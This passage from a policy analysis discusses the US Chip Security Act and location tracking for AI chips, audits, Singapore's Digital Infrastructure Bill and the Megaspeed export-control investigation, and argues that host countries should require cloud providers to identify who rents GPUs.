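In private, NVIDIA seems to have been less doubtful about chip tracking. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. But his account fits with what NVIDIA already offers. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers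 monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country each chip is in. A smuggler could presumably avoid this monitoring by not installing the software.

Critics also worry that attackers could exploit the location feature, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require a kill switch or anything else that would stop a chip from working. This answers the fear of remote shutdown, but new software that only reports a location can still have flaws. Audits avoid that risk but cost more in staff and travel.

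Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones. With a few weeks' notice, an owner with some chips in China could borrow similar machines to replace them, so inspectors would need to check serial numbers as well as count the chips. She also thinks the deadlines are too long. Chips already installed abroad might escape the requirement unless someone moved or transferred them.

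The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's version would probably include it. On 8 December the House's version included it too, and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

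Location checks would do little to trace who rents chips. If Moonshot rented GB300s in Thailand, which is consistent with Kratsios's accusation, a perfect tracking system would have shown the chips in Thailand, where their owner said they were. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, made the same point on 1 December: "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question." He said the other half is who can use it remotely (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

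It still helps to know where the chips are in a case like Megaspeed's, where investigators have to find out whether a company rented its chips to Chinese customers or sent them to China. If a location check showed that the chips were in Malaysia, smuggling would be unlikely, and the investigators could concentrate on the company's customers.

NVIDIA could ask about those customers itself. It announced expanded export-control and national-security programmes at the end of November, shortly before Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026). These programmes would help most with tracing if they required NVIDIA's cloud partners to identify final users.

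### What host countries can require

A country can inspect data centres on its territory, demand the operators' records and withdraw their permission to operate, without the conflicts of law that arise when a foreign government asks for the same records. Few host countries seem to have used these powers to find out who rents GPUs.

Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. It will require licences for data centres that serve other companies and whose computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts, and for cloud companies that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres are large enough to need one, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). Licensees must plan for disasters, manage security risks and report serious incidents,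 or face fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. A separate energy-efficiency licence starts at 3 megawatts.

MDDI's announcement, *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), mentions no duty to identify customers. The thresholds would also be poorly suited to that purpose. At 1.25 kilowatts each, the 760 H100s that trigger the US licence requirement draw just under 1 megawatt, so they could be in a building too small for either Singapore licence. Because the revenue threshold counts only users in Singapore, a cloud company could rent all its GPUs to users abroad and never reach it.

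The government could still add customer checks. It is working out the detailed rules and can change them without a new law, though it might need one if the checks went beyond the bill's purposes of security, resilience and energy efficiency.

When US officials refer to Singapore's standard, they mean something different, which so far is mostly a hope. Helberg said that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had already offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips. On 24 November he said the two governments were working on a way for the United States to enforce its own export controls there.

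The Megaspeed investigation shows how difficult that could be. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Two of the six, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, helped finance Megaspeed. More than a year after the first press reports about Megaspeed, the US and Singaporean governments were still trying to establish who had used the chips it bought. The journalist Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that, according to the prime minister, Singapore lacked full information on where chips end up and had not received all the details it requested from the United States. If providers had to record their final users from the start, investigators would have less to reconstruct.

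Host countries have a commercial reason to hesitate over stricter rules. When Singapore's parliament debated its bill, members asked whether such rules would send investment to neighbouring countries. Those countries may not be more welcoming, however. Thailand froze approvals for new data centres in 2026 while it worked on national standards, because of pressure on power, water and land.

The United States could also encourage careful customer checks by granting licences faster to providers that carry them out. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all now need US licences for advanced chips, and Helberg promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access. Under such a policy, a provider that moved to a lax country would risk having no new chips to rent out. But the US government does not appear to have published what the checks would have to include, so a provider in Singapore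 cannot yet know what would qualify.
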